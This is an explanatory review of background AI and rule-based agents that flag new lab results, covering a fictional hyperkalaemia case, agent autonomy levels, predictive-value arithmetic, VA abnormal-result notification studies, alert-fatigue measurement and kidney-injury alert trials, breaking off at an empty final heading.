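# Background AI agents that act on new lab results: clinician review, alert fatigue and safety evidence

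## How a background agent turns a new lab result into a proposal

A background clinical agent is software that starts by itself when new patient data arrive and then produces a flag, a proposal or an action. The data usually come through the electronic health record (EHR), the system in which a hospital or clinic keeps its notes, results, messages and orders. A flag is the agent's judgment that a result or decision needs a clinician's attention, however it is displayed. These agents are a form of clinical decision support, an older and broader category that covers any software that gives clinicians advice about a particular patient. The category includes both a one-line rule that warns when potassium exceeds 6.0 and a large language model (the type of program behind chatbots) that reads the whole chart.

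Researchers use the word "agent" loosely. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) mapped 557 studies of medical agents from 2022 to July 2026. It included a system if it carried out a multistep task towards a goal and had at least one further feature, such as planning, the use of outside tools, memory between steps or correction from feedback. A chatbot that looks up guidelines before it answers a doctor meets these criteria. Background agents differ from other agents in what triggers them. *VitalAgent* (2026) describes a program for wearable heart monitors that can either answer a user's questions or watch the incoming signal unprompted, using the same memory, reasoning and tools for both.

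### One potassium result, from the laboratory to the log

This example uses a fictional patient, a 71-year-old woman with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. She takes ramipril, which lowers blood pressure but also makes the kidneys hold on to potassium. Her general practice takes a routine blood sample on a Friday morning, and at 5:40 pm the laboratory reports a potassium of 6.1 mmol/L (usual range 3.5 to 5.0). Too much potassium in the blood (hyperkalaemia) can disturb the heart's rhythm and, at worst, stop the heart. The UK Kidney Association's guideline, *Treatment of Acute Hyperkalaemia in Adults* (Alfonzo, Harrison and colleagues, 2026), classes 6.0 to 6.4 as moderate and 6.5 or more as severe. It describes moderate cases as the hardest to decide, especially when the patient does not seem very ill.

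When the laboratory's system sends a result to the EHR, the EHR sends out a message that a new result exists, and that message starts the agent. Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, call this event-triggered activation, in which software monitors an outside stream of signals and begins work when a set condition holds, without a prompt from a user. A laboratory may send the same result twice, once as preliminary and once as final, and an agent that doesn't check for duplicates will flag it twice. Brief false signals can also trigger an agent. VitalAgent guards against them by raising an alert only when it detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in three consecutive ten-second windows. A blood test gives the agent only one number, which may be wrong, so the agent can't check it this way.

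This happens often with potassium, because blood cells hold far more of it than the fluid around them and leak it when someone handles the tube badly. In the emergency department that *Hyperkalemia or Not?* examined, about a third of the high-potassium samples were falsely high, though the researchers could not always tell a false value from a real one that had quickly settled. Laboratories automatically check for burst red cells, but the check misses some spoiled samples. *Spurious Hyperkalemia Without Hemolysis* (Umińska, Wieczorek-Breitzke and Ćwiklińska, 2026) reports a healthy 63-year-old man whose potassium was 6.4 in one sample and 5.1 in a new one the next day. Because of the summer heat, his practice had refrigerated the first tube until the courier came at about 1 p.m. The check found no burst cells. When the same researchers refrigerated samples from 17 other patients for eight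 hours, potassium rose by about 20% on average. At that rate, a true value of 5.1 would be reported as 6.1. An agent could allow for some of this if the record held the times of collection and analysis, but the refrigeration was discovered only because someone interviewed the person who had drawn the blood.

Next the agent looks up earlier potassium results, kidney function, the drug list, diagnoses and recent notes in the patient's record. In *From Days to Minutes*, Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) describe this step for Sentinel, an agent that their company, AnsibleHealth, built to sort the blood pressure, oxygen and weight readings that patients take at home. Sentinel gives a language model 21 look-up tools. The model fetched demographics, diagnoses, drugs, past encounters and previous readings every time, and decided case by case what else to look up. It made about 14 tool calls for a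 reading it eventually classed as an emergency and about 9 for one it classed as no issue.

This step can go wrong if the agent uses the wrong baseline. If the patient's last five potassium results were between 5.5 and 5.8, a result of 6.1 is a small change for her but well outside the laboratory's range. Kim and colleagues tested a comparison program that flagged readings unusual for that patient over the previous 30 days. It missed 85 of the 104 readings that clinicians judged to need action, because it had come to treat long-standing abnormal values as normal. Missing records can also mislead the agent. Suppose an out-of-hours doctor prescribed her the antibiotic trimethoprim on Tuesday. Alfonzo and colleagues advise caution with trimethoprim in anyone who takes drugs like ramipril. If the prescription is held in another organisation's system, the agent will find her ramipril and kidney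 disease and produce a plausible explanation that leaves out trimethoprim.

A potassium of 6.1 may need a response within a day or within hours, depending on the patient's condition. Alfonzo and colleagues recommend a repeat test within one day for a moderate result found outside hospital. They suggest hospital assessment if the patient is acutely unwell, particularly if her kidney function has suddenly worsened. Blakeman (2016) reported expert ratings in which 39 of 40 scenarios combining moderate hyperkalaemia with a laboratory warning of acute kidney injury needed a clinician's response within six hours. The agent can read the creatinine value from the same blood sample, a measure of kidney function that helps determine the urgency, but someone has to telephone the patient to find out whether she has been vomiting since Thursday.

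Sentinel sorts readings into four levels. Emergency readings call for contacting the patient within an hour, and urgent readings within a day. Readings marked "monitor" can wait up to two weeks for review, and the lowest level needs no action. When three clinicians graded each of 500 readings, all three chose the same level for only 43%, so some of what looks like agent error is disagreement among clinicians about the right level.

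The agent then has to notify a clinician. An interruptive alert is one that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, while other alerts wait in a list. A phone call interrupts more than any on-screen alert. Under a protocol from York Hospitals, an NHS organisation in England, a potassium of 6.5 or more requires an urgent phone call, so a 6.1 would probably go to an electronic inbox. The doctor who ordered the test may not work on Fridays, and the weekend out-of-hours service may not have access to the practice's messages. In that case, a flag sent on Friday waits until Monday unless a rule passes unanswered flags to a second person after a fixed time. Making every flag interruptive causes alert fatigue, in which clinicians ignore or dismiss alerts more often as the number of alerts, or the share that are useless, grows. Kim and colleagues cite studies in which clinicians overrode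 between 38% and 60% of alerts.

The message also needs a next step. A sensible draft would propose telephoning the patient that evening, repeating the potassium test within a day and deciding whether to stop ramipril. Alfonzo and colleagues recommend stopping drugs of ramipril's type when potassium is 6.0 or above, unless the patient qualifies for one of two newer medicines that bind potassium in the gut. During an acute illness, they recommend withholding these drugs if potassium is raised at all. Until July 2026 the guideline allowed only specialists to start one of the binders, sodium zirconium cyclosilicate, but it now allows general practitioners to start it too. If the patient's potassium stayed high, an agent using the older text would draft a referral she might not need.

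A draft can also be medically correct but impossible to carry out. Right Decisions' *Hyperkalaemia*, Scottish guidance for primary care, states that community services have no routine blood tests at weekends or out of hours. An order for a repeat test at the practice on Saturday morning would follow the guideline, but nobody would be there to take the blood. Local rules also differ. The York protocol allows 24 to 48 hours for the repeat test, while the national guideline allows one day.

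In many of these systems, nothing the software proposes takes effect until a clinician approves it. The doctor on call can sign the draft, change it or reject it. Signing takes the least effort, so there is a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough or to miss what the machine did not flag. A doctor who reads that ramipril is the likely cause has less reason to ask about new antibiotics. A doctor can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a true flag because the patient has long-standing kidney disease and a run of similar flags turned out to be false alarms.

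Finally, the system logs what data the agent used, what it proposed, who decided and when, and ideally the patient's outcome. These entries are ambiguous, which makes them unreliable as corrections for the agent. A dismissal may mean that the flag was wrong, that the doctor had already phoned the patient, or that the doctor was too busy to act on it. A normal result the day after an abnormal one may mean that the first sample was spoiled or that treatment worked. *SuperSenseDoctor* (2026) describes a contactless home-monitoring agent in which clinicians' reviews refine each patient's baseline, which feeds into the thresholds for later flags. With this design, one careless review can suppress a later correct flag.

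### Four degrees of independence

The agent could have given the doctor on call more or less than a draft. With a flag alone, it reports only that a potassium of 6.1 needs review. A written proposal adds advice, such as repeating the test within a day and considering pausing ramipril. A queued order is a test or drug order that software prepares but that has no effect until a clinician signs it. Here, the repeat test would already be in the EHR, awaiting a signature. If it can act without sign-off, the agent books the test or cancels the prescription itself, and a clinician learns of it afterwards.

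Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, use a similar scale for medical language models, from L0 to L3. At L0 a model explains and at L1 it extracts and summarises, so it does not advise on a patient's care at either level. At L2 it recommends without acting, which covers the written proposal and most flags. At L3 it plans and uses tools under human supervision. In their L3 example, which is almost identical to the queued order, the model assembles prior results, drafts an order and queues it for sign-off. The scale has no level for an agent that acts unsupervised.

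The agent's degree of autonomy matters most when nobody responds. If a flag, a proposal or an unsigned order goes unanswered, the patient's high potassium goes untreated. An agent allowed to act alone avoids that, but it can also stop a drug she needs because her blood sample was refrigerated, which can falsely raise the potassium reading. The degree of autonomy also affects how much checking the doctor does. Responding to a flag means opening the chart and working out a plan, whereas a queued order may take one click, so a mistake in it is more likely to get through. It therefore makes sense to set the degree of autonomy separately for each action. A needless repeat blood test means an extra trip and another needle, but stopping a heart or kidney drug on a false result can do more harm. A hospital might reasonably let its agent book the test but not change the prescription.

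### Threshold rule, risk score and language model

A fixed threshold rule compares a number with a cut-off, for example flagging any potassium of 6.0 or more. It gives the same answer every time and anyone can inspect it, but it does not use the rest of the chart. A statistical risk score combines many values, such as age, creatinine and blood pressure, using weights its developers fitted to the records of earlier patients. It returns a probability, and somebody still has to choose the level at which it flags. It can use only the inputs its developers built in. A language-model agent reads free text and chooses what to look up, so it could find the trimethoprim in a letter that no risk score takes as input. It is also slower and more expensive, it can state things the chart does not contain, and it may give different answers if run twice.

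Kim and colleagues tested a set of fixed thresholds, the patient-specific statistical detector and their language-model agent on the same 467 home readings. The results are measured by sensitivity, the share of true problems that the software flags, and specificity, the share of non-problems that it leaves unflagged.

| System | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flags that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
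| Fixed thresholds | 98.1% | 59.2% | 40.8% |
| Patient's own 30-day range | 18.3% | 93.9% | 46.3% |
| Language-model agent | 88.5% | 85.7% | 63.9% |

The thresholds missed only 2 true problems but flagged more than half of all readings. The agent missed 12 but raised about a third as many false flags (52 against 148). Whether that is better overall depends on what happened to the extra ten patients, which a retrospective study cannot show. The study's authors all work for the company that built the agent, and their reference answer was the majority vote of three clinicians who often disagreed. The readings were vital signs, which go wrong in different ways from lab results. The patient-specific detector is also cruder than a proper risk score, so its poor result is weak evidence against such scores.

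Sentinel's answers also varied. Kim and colleagues submitted 100 readings five times each, and the agent gave the same urgency level all five times for 83 of them. For the other 17, the level assigned to the patient depended partly on which run the clinic got. A threshold rule would have given the same level every time for all 100 readings.

Designers can combine the approaches. In *SuperSenseDoctor*, a deterministic program screens every incoming state against thresholds and the patient's baseline, and normal periods never reach the language model. High-risk combinations follow a fixed "reflex" path, and the remaining events go to the language model with a limited package of evidence. One reason to use this arrangement is cost. Sentinel needed a median of 94.5 seconds and $0.34 per reading, so a laboratory that reports 10,000 results a day would spend roughly $3,400 a day.

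### Why most flags can be false

Sensitivity and specificity describe how well the software separates problems from non-problems. A doctor who receives a flag needs to know the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that turn out to be true problems. The PPV depends heavily on how rare the problems are.

Suppose a laboratory produces 10,000 results a day, of which 100 need action, and an agent checks them with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The agent would flag 90 of the 100 and miss 10. It would also wrongly flag 495 (5%) of the other 9,900. Clinicians would receive 585 flags a day, about 15% of them correct. At two minutes a flag, reading them all would take 19.5 hours of clinician time a day.

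Written generally, with p for the share of results that need action (the base rate):

PPV = (sensitivity × p) ÷ (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Better sensitivity barely helps here. An agent that caught all 100 problems would still send 595 flags, of which 17% were true. The false flags come from the 9,900 unremarkable results, so raising the share of true flags requires higher specificity. For half the flags to be true, the agent can send only 90 false ones, which requires a specificity of about 99.1%. The next table keeps sensitivity at 90% and specificity at 95% and changes only the base rate. Its last column gives the specificity needed for half the flags to be true.

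| Results needing action, per 10,000 | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true | Specificity needed for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 500 | 2% | 99.9% |
| 49 | 44 | 498 | 8% | 99.6% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% | 99.1% |
| 420 | 378 | 479 | 44% | 96.1% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% | 90.0% |

The rows for 49 and 420 are based on a study, cited by Alfonzo and colleagues, that found a potassium above 5.5 in 0.49% of the general population and 4.2% of people with chronic kidney disease. These figures only roughly match the share of people who need action, because a raised potassium does not always call for it. If the shares were equal, 8% of the agent's flags would be right in the general population, compared with 44% among kidney patients. Restricting an agent to higher-risk patients is often the easiest way to make its flags worth reading, though it leaves everyone else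 uncovered.

Sentinel's 64% PPV also depends on the base rate, which was high. Clinicians judged that 104 of the 467 readings (22%) needed action. If 1% of readings needed action and the agent's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, only about 6% of its flags would be true. The real figure might be higher, because its specificity would probably rise with more plainly normal readings. But the published PPV alone can't be used to predict how the agent would perform elsewhere.

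A hospital can measure an agent's accuracy on its own patients before use through silent testing, which means running the agent on live patient data while hiding its output from clinicians. The team first has to define "needing action." The refrigerated tube called for a second test but no treatment, and a team that counts it as a true problem will report better accuracy than a team that does not. Silent testing also doesn't show how clinicians respond to flags, because they never see them.

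### How few studies cover this design

Vatsal and colleagues reviewed 49 papers on language-model agents in medicine, published between October 2023 and June 2025, and scored each on 29 features. Three fully supported activation by events, one did so in part, and 45 did not. One of the three, Agent Hospital, is a simulation. About 12% of the systems let a person approve or redirect the agent while it ran, and about 86% had no such step. Vatsal and colleagues advise developers to connect agents to governed streams of events and to use explicit approval queues so that a person reviews each proposal before it takes effect.

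Their count leaves out systems in which rules or a statistical model make the decisions, so it excludes the older alerts that hospitals have run for years. It also stops in mid-2025, so it misses Sentinel, VitalAgent and SuperSenseDoctor, which appeared in 2026. All three use vital signs or body-sensor data, and none is triggered by a lab result. Fan and colleagues, whose search ran to 23 July 2026, found that most of the evidence on medical agents still came from public benchmarks, simulations, retrospective datasets and small expert assessments.

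## Abnormal-result notices in US veterans' clinics

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the armed forces. By 2008 its electronic health record (EHR) included a very simple background agent. When certain blood results crossed a threshold, or a radiologist coded a scan as abnormal, the software notified the clinician who had ordered the test. It did not read the rest of the chart or suggest a next step. The VA's experience gives a good idea of what happens when software delivers abnormal results reliably and leaves the rest to the clinician.

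*Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues, 2009) describes how the inbox worked. A window called View Alert appeared when a clinician logged in or moved from one patient's record to another, and it listed notices about all of that clinician's patients. Clinicians could ignore the window, so the notices were not interruptive alerts. A notice disappeared from the list once a clinician opened it, or after two weeks if no one did. The EHR logged every opening, so researchers could compare the log with later entries in the patient's chart.

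### Opened notices with no follow-up

Singh and Thomas (2010), in *Notification of Abnormal Lab Test Results In An Electronic Medical Record*, tracked four kinds of abnormal-result notice from May to December 2008. The triggers were a very high three-month blood sugar measure (haemoglobin A1c of 15% or more), a positive hepatitis C antibody test, a high prostate-specific antigen (PSA), which can indicate prostate cancer, and a high level of the hormone that signals an underactive thyroid. None of these results is an emergency, but all need a response. The 78,158 tests produced 1,163 notices, or about one for every 67 tests.

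The researchers checked whether a clinician opened each notice within two weeks. They then reviewed records and contacted clinicians to find out whether anyone had acted on the result within 30 days, for example by contacting the patient or starting treatment. Clinicians left 119 notices (10.2%) unopened, and 79 results (6.8%) had no timely follow-up. Timely follow-up was missing for 6.4% of the opened notices and 10.1% of the unopened ones, a difference that could be due to chance (P = .13).

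These percentages imply that clinicians had opened the notices for about 67 of the 79 missed results, and that someone acted on the results in about 107 of the 119 unopened notices. This can happen when a clinician sees a result in the chart during a visit or phone call and never clicks on the notice. Whether a notice was opened is therefore a poor guide to whether the patient got care.

The earlier study by Singh and colleagues covered X-rays and other scans at the Houston VA medical centre and its satellite clinics, and the results were similar.

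| | Laboratory notices | Imaging notices |
|---|---|---|
| Tests performed | 78,158 | 123,638 |
| Notices sent | 1,163 | 1,196 |
| Not opened within two weeks | 119 (10.2%) | 217 (18.1%) |
| No timely follow-up (30 days for laboratory, 4 weeks for imaging) | 79 (6.8%) | 92 (7.7%) |
| No timely follow-up, opened notices | 6.4% | 7.3% |
| No timely follow-up, unopened notices | 10.1% | 9.7% |

Neither study found a statistically significant benefit from opening a notice, but both found a lower lapse rate for opened notices. Pooling the two gives a lapse rate of 6.8% for opened notices and 9.8% for unopened ones, though this is a rough comparison because the tests differed. Opening a notice probably helps a little, but opening every notice would have prevented only about 10 of the 171 lapses, assuming the unopened ones would then have had the same lapse rate as the rest.

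One likely reason is that opening a notice removed it from the inbox, so a doctor who opened one between appointments, meaning to phone the patient later, lost her only reminder. Singh and colleagues recommended keeping each notice on the screen until the clinician signs it and states what action she has taken. They also wanted the EHR to track the clinician's response instead of the click that opened the notice.

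Nine months after the tests, 26 of the 92 missed imaging results had led to a new diagnosis, 11 of which were cancer. Of the 92, 87 had led to further tests or treatment, and in the other five cases the patient had not come back. The delays would probably have been longer without the study, because the researchers phoned the clinicians when they found a lapse at four weeks.

In the laboratory study, the odds of a lapse were about seven times as high when a result pointed to a new diagnosis as when the patient had a known one (odds ratio 7.35, 95% confidence interval 4.16 to 12.97). For rare events, an odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks. Part of the difference may be because patients with a known disease are usually already being treated. Another 202 notices (17.4%) came from unnecessary tests. Software that reads the chart could put notices of possible new diagnoses first and hold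 back redundant ones.

### Notices sent to two clinicians

As a safeguard, the VA's EHR sent a second copy of an abnormal-result notice to the patient's regular primary care clinician when someone else had ordered the test, such as a trainee, a specialist or a covering colleague. About half of the imaging notices (607 of 1,196) went to two people.

Singh and colleagues found that 24.0% of notices sent to two recipients went unopened, compared with 12.0% of those sent to one, even though they counted a notice as opened if either recipient opened it. If two clinicians each independently left 12% of notices unopened, both would miss the same one only about 1.4% of the time. After adjustment for other factors, the odds that nobody opened the notice were about twice as high with two recipients (odds ratio 2.02, 95% confidence interval 1.22 to 3.36).

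The evidence on follow-up is weaker. Follow-up was missing for 8.7% of results sent to two clinicians and 6.6% of those sent to one, a difference that could be chance. The adjusted odds ratio for missing follow-up was 1.99, but its confidence interval ran from 1.06 to 3.48, so the true effect could be close to zero. The VA also did not assign second recipients at random, because whether a notice had one depended on who ordered the test. Trainees, who worked in the outpatient clinic for only half a day to a day every two weeks, left 49% of their notices unopened, and statistical adjustment may not fully account for such differences. The finding also concerns imaging, so applying it to blood results is a reasonable inference but still an inference.

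Singh and colleagues suggest that each clinician may have assumed the other was dealing with the result. Seven of the clinicians they phoned about lapses said, without being asked, that someone else was responsible. The primary care clinician may also have been badly placed to act on a specialist's test. In *The frequency of missed test results and associated treatment delays*, Wahls and Cram (2007) surveyed VA primary care clinicians and found that almost 7% of visits were to help patients get results of tests that specialists had ordered. Almost half of the clinicians said they often did not know the clinical significance of those results.

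The Houston data complicate the common remedy of notifying more people. VA OIG (2020), a report from the department's inspector general, repeated a recommendation that the VA's new EHR have a fail-safe system for communicating and tracking results among several staff members, and a way to monitor what the responsible clinician had done. The Houston data suggest that the monitoring matters more. Singh and colleagues wanted every institution to publish a policy on whether the ordering clinician or the primary care clinician must act. The equivalent for an agent is to send each flag to one named person and involve a second only if the first does not respond in time. Their study did not compare this approach with notifying two people at once.

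### Overloaded inboxes

The abnormal results in these studies were a small part of what clinicians received. Singh and colleagues surveyed VA primary care clinicians between June and November 2010 and published the results in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2013. The American College of Physicians summarised them in I.M. Matters' *'Information overload' may cause missed EHR alerts* (2013). Of 5,001 clinicians invited, 2,590 (51.8%) replied. Respondents reported a median of 63 alerts a day, and 86.9% called the number excessive. While 69.6% said they received more than they could manage effectively, 29.8% said they had personally missed abnormal results in the past year, delaying a patient's care.

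Clinicians who said they received more alerts than they could manage had about twice the odds of reporting a missed result that delayed care (odds ratio 2.20). The number of alerts they reported receiving was not related to missed results. Clinicians who found the EHR easy to use had lower odds (0.64), and those more worried about handing their alerts to a covering colleague had higher odds (1.86).

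This does not prove that volume is harmless. Clinicians reported the counts from memory, and 63 alerts may be manageable for a doctor with a good nurse and free time but not for a doctor without either. Cause could also run the other way, since a clinician who has missed a cancer result may later judge the inbox to have been unmanageable. Nearly half of those invited did not reply, and the most frustrated clinicians may have been the most likely to answer. Still, the researchers concluded that cutting the number of alerts might not be enough by itself. Removing ten useless notices a day may change little if clinicians still have no protected time for the rest.

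VA OIG (2021) examined allegations about a backlog in which at least 12 clinicians each had between 5,000 and 10,000 unaddressed notices. At 63 notices a day, 5,000 would be about 79 days' worth. The allegations included possible delays in cancer diagnosis for hundreds of patients and a failure to treat hundreds of patients with diabetes or heart disease who had abnormal results. The inspectors noted that a clinician can manage a result in the chart without addressing its notice. A backlog of 5,000 notices therefore does not mean 5,000 neglected results, which makes backlog size hard to use as a safety measure.

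### Searching for follow-up that never happened

Alternatively, software can search the records for abnormal results with no sign of a repeat test, referral or treatment after a set time, and flag only those patients.

In the Houston imaging data, 131 of the 1,196 results that generated a notice had no documented response four weeks later. Follow-up was unnecessary or pointless for 20 of these, for instance because the patient had died or was already receiving the right care. The researchers phoned clinicians about the other 111 and confirmed a lapse in 92. Flagging only the results with no documented response at four weeks would therefore have been right 70% of the time. If the aim is only to catch lapses, flagging all 1,196 on the day of the result would have been right 7.7% of the time. The 70% is probably a best case, because people reviewed those charts by hand and software might misread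 some of them. A four-week delay may be tolerable for a suspicious X-ray, but it would be dangerous for a potassium of 6.1.

In a cluster-randomised trial published in the Journal of Clinical Oncology in 2015, Murphy and colleagues tested a system in which software searched records for patients whose work-up for possible cancer seemed late, and staff then contacted their clinicians. Cluster-randomised trials assign patients in groups, such as all the patients of one doctor, so that a doctor who becomes more careful after a reminder doesn't also change the care of patients in the comparison group. According to the systematic review *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, which describes the trial as covering several cancers, the intervention shortened the time to diagnostic evaluation, and more patients received follow-up care.

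The review also describes a related trial in which staff combined a software search with a review of the records, then escalated from emailing the clinician to telephoning and finally to telling the clinical directors. Follow-up and diagnosis came sooner, but some clinicians still did not respond, which reduced the benefit and made back-up strategies necessary.

Having a person follow up on the flag may have helped because they can read the chart before calling, which removes many false flags. A phone call also makes clear who is responsible for the result and is harder to ignore than a line in a list. In the Houston study, clinicians had taken the appropriate action in 46 of the 92 lapses within a week of the researchers' call. That is encouraging, but clinicians had still not acted on the other half, and the study had no comparison group.

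The Houston study also recorded whether radiologists spoke to a clinician as well as sending a notice. Among patients who were not admitted to hospital, follow-up was missing for 3 of 206 results (1.5%) after a conversation and for 84 of 745 (11.3%) after a notice alone. Much of this gap probably reflects urgency, because radiologists mostly called about life-threatening findings. Murphy's trial combined the search with personal contact, so its result does not show how much each contributed. A hospital that bought the software and sent its output to the same crowded inbox could not assume it would get the same benefit.

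People who track results also make mistakes. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays* analysed the VA's own investigations into delayed diagnoses. In five cases a tracking system eventually caught the problem. For example, a nurse working through a registry noticed a positive stool test and told the clinician to order a colonoscopy. In other cases the tracking failed, once because nobody had entered a melanoma into the biopsy tracking system and once because the software that recalled patients for colonoscopy malfunctioned.

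Patients can follow up on results too, if they know about them. Baylor College of Medicine's *Policy and Practice Impacts* describes a July 2023 national VA policy that patients should receive their results within 14 days, or within 7 days if the result needs action. The VA uses the policy as a basis for measuring performance.

More recent work has used searches of this kind on a larger scale. *Medical Home Implementation and Follow-Up of Cancer-Related Abnormal Test Results* applied them to VA records from 2006 to 2019 to estimate how often clinicians missed follow-up of six cancer-related tests before and after a reorganisation of primary care. In Australia, a 2025 cluster-randomised trial, *Future Health Today and patients at risk of undiagnosed cancer*, put the search into general practice software. Its algorithms identified 7,555 patients with anaemia or iron deficiency, high platelet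 counts or raised PSA, and recommended further investigations to practices in the intervention group. The trial's main outcome was the proportion of patients followed up according to guidelines at 12 months, which is a much better measure than the number of notices opened. *Implementation of a Quality Improvement and Clinical Decision Support Tool*, a companion study of the 21 practices that received the tool, describes the training sessions, benchmarking reports and other help they were given.

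### Measuring alert fatigue

Studies of alert fatigue usually report an override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss or ignore. These rates, including the 38% to 60% that Kim and colleagues cite, are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the dismissals were correct. Suppose two clinics each receive 100 alerts, 40 of them true, and each dismisses 60. If the first dismisses only false alerts and the second dismisses 36 false and 24 true ones, both have an override rate of 60%, but the second has ignored 24 of the 40 real problems.

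*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 earlier systematic reviews to look for a better measure of alert fatigue. Only one gave a working definition of alert fatigue, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Twelve reported the number of alerts, ten reported override rates and ten acceptance rates. Only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. Most of the 22 reviews were of medium quality, and these counts are approximate because some reviews may have covered the same original studies.

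High override rates can also have causes other than fatigue. Ray and colleagues discuss a study of drug-order alerts in outpatient clinics, in which override rates varied widely by type of alert. Drug interaction warnings had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate overall. The researchers argue that if clinicians were simply worn out, they would dismiss all types at similar rates. The clinicians may instead have underestimated how serious the interactions were, or the warnings may have explained the danger badly. More selective warnings would help tired clinicians, but if the warnings are badly worded, greater selectivity could remove true alerts without fixing the wording.

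Repetition doesn't have a simple effect either. Ray and colleagues cite studies, including one by Ancker and colleagues (2017) on workload and repeated alerts, in which the relationship between the number of alerts and their acceptance was inconsistent and non-linear. This matters for the proposal to keep VA notices on the screen until someone acts. At 63 alerts a day, such a list would grow quickly. Singh and colleagues recognized this problem and suggested withdrawing notices that are no longer needed, for example when the patient has died or the radiologist has already phoned. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed other options, such as ranking alerts by risk and sending some to pharmacists instead of doctors.

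Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a significant and lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other influences. If clinicians acted correctly on 80% of an agent's flags in its first months and on 60% a year later, while the flags stayed equally accurate and the clinics equally busy, that would count as fatigue. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the measure. It could also miss fatigue in clinicians who are already exhausted by other alerts, because they may respond badly to a new agent from its first day, leaving no good baseline for comparison.

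By this standard, the VA studies cannot show whether alert fatigue caused the missed results. Each study measured follow-up over a single period of about eight months, with no earlier baseline. To learn whether its agent is causing alert fatigue, a hospital would have to start measuring when it switches the agent on and have someone judge a sample of clinicians' responses against the patients' charts.

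## Automatic alerts for kidney injury

The VA studies had no control group whose clinicians received no notices, so they cannot show whether the notices improved patients' health. Several large randomised trials have made that comparison for alerts about acute kidney injury, an abrupt fall in the kidneys' ability to filter the blood. The condition affects roughly 15% of hospital patients, and software can detect it from one blood test, creatinine. In most of the trials, care changed a little and patients did no better.

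### How creatinine triggers an alert

Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, so a rise suggests they are filtering less. Most alerts use a definition from Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes (KDIGO), an international guideline organisation. Under this definition, a patient has acute kidney injury if creatinine rises by at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours, or reaches 1.5 times its baseline within seven days. The injury is stage 2 if creatinine reaches twice its baseline and stage 3 if it reaches three times. KDIGO also counts low urine output, but alerts usually omit it because wards record it unreliably.

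For example, a man admitted with pneumonia on Monday morning has a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL, which rises to 1.1 on Tuesday and 1.4 on Wednesday morning. The software flags stage 1 injury because the rise of 0.4 in 48 hours exceeds the 0.3 threshold, even though 1.4 is less than 1.5 times the baseline. If his creatinine had instead risen by 0.1 a day and reached 1.4 on Friday, it would have met neither condition and the software would not have sent an alert. The 0.3 condition is easy to meet in people with chronic kidney disease. For a patient whose creatinine is usually 3.0, a rise of 0.3 is only 10%.

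The definition does not specify which earlier value is the baseline. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested an alert that used the lowest value from the previous seven days, which can produce false alerts. If a patient's creatinine is normally 1.2, and intravenous fluids dilute it to 0.8 on his first day, a gradual return to 1.2 four days later would trigger the alert because 1.2 is 1.5 times the lowest value.

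*Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients* (Churpek, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) instead used the median of all values from the six months before admission. With that baseline, the same patient would not trigger an alert. It also helps detect injury in a patient whose creatinine is normally 0.9 but is 1.8 on arrival and never rises further, which a seven-day baseline taken only from hospital tests would miss. But 39 of the 180 patients in the trial had no earlier values, so the researchers had to use the first hospital result. They later found 22 patients whose creatinine fell so much during the study that they had probably arrived with an unrecognised injury.

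Laboratory errors also cause a few false alerts. In the 2021 trial, 11 of 6,030 patients qualified only because of creatinine errors that the laboratory later corrected. Otherwise, the alerts are correct almost by definition, because the rule uses the same criteria that define kidney injury. But many of these injuries are brief. In the same trial, 71% of usual-care patients had an injury that lasted less than two days.

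### Two trials of general alerts

Wilson and colleagues published the first randomised trial of kidney injury alerts in the Lancet in 2015. They assigned 1,201 adults at the University of Pennsylvania to the alert and 1,192 to usual care, according to *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review for children's kidney specialists. *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury* reports that the software paged the patient's clinician and a pharmacist within an hour, with a message that linked to the study's website and the KDIGO guidelines.

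The main outcome, which combined death, dialysis (using a machine to clean the blood) and the largest change in creatinine over seven days, did not differ between the groups. Clinicians called in kidney specialists and prescribed kidney-damaging drugs about as often in both groups. The odds ratio was 1.25 for dialysis (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.74) and 1.16 for death (0.81 to 1.68). Both ratios are in the direction of harm, but both intervals include 1, which would mean no effect.

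The 2021 trial used an interruptive alert at six hospitals of the Yale New Haven Health System in the north-eastern United States. A pop-up appeared whenever a clinician who could write orders opened the patient's chart. Clinicians could silence it for themselves for 48 hours by agreeing or disagreeing with the diagnosis. The pop-up linked to a set of low-risk orders, such as urine tests and kidney scans, but gave no advice specific to the patient. For patients in the usual-care group, the software logged the alert without displaying it.

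The main outcome was progression to a higher stage of injury, dialysis or death within 14 days. It occurred in 653 of 3,059 patients with alerts (21.3%) and 622 of 2,971 without (20.9%), a relative risk of 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). The alert is therefore unlikely to have reduced the risk by more than about 7% in relative terms. Clinicians ordered somewhat more intravenous fluids and urine tests for patients with alerts, and recorded the diagnosis for 70% of them, compared with 63% of patients without alerts. But kidney specialists saw about 24% of patients in both groups.

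Each patient's alert reached a median of seven clinicians. In the Houston imaging study, notices sent to two people went unopened more often than notices sent to one. Something similar could have happened in this trial, but it did not test how the number of recipients affected responses.

### Higher mortality at two hospitals

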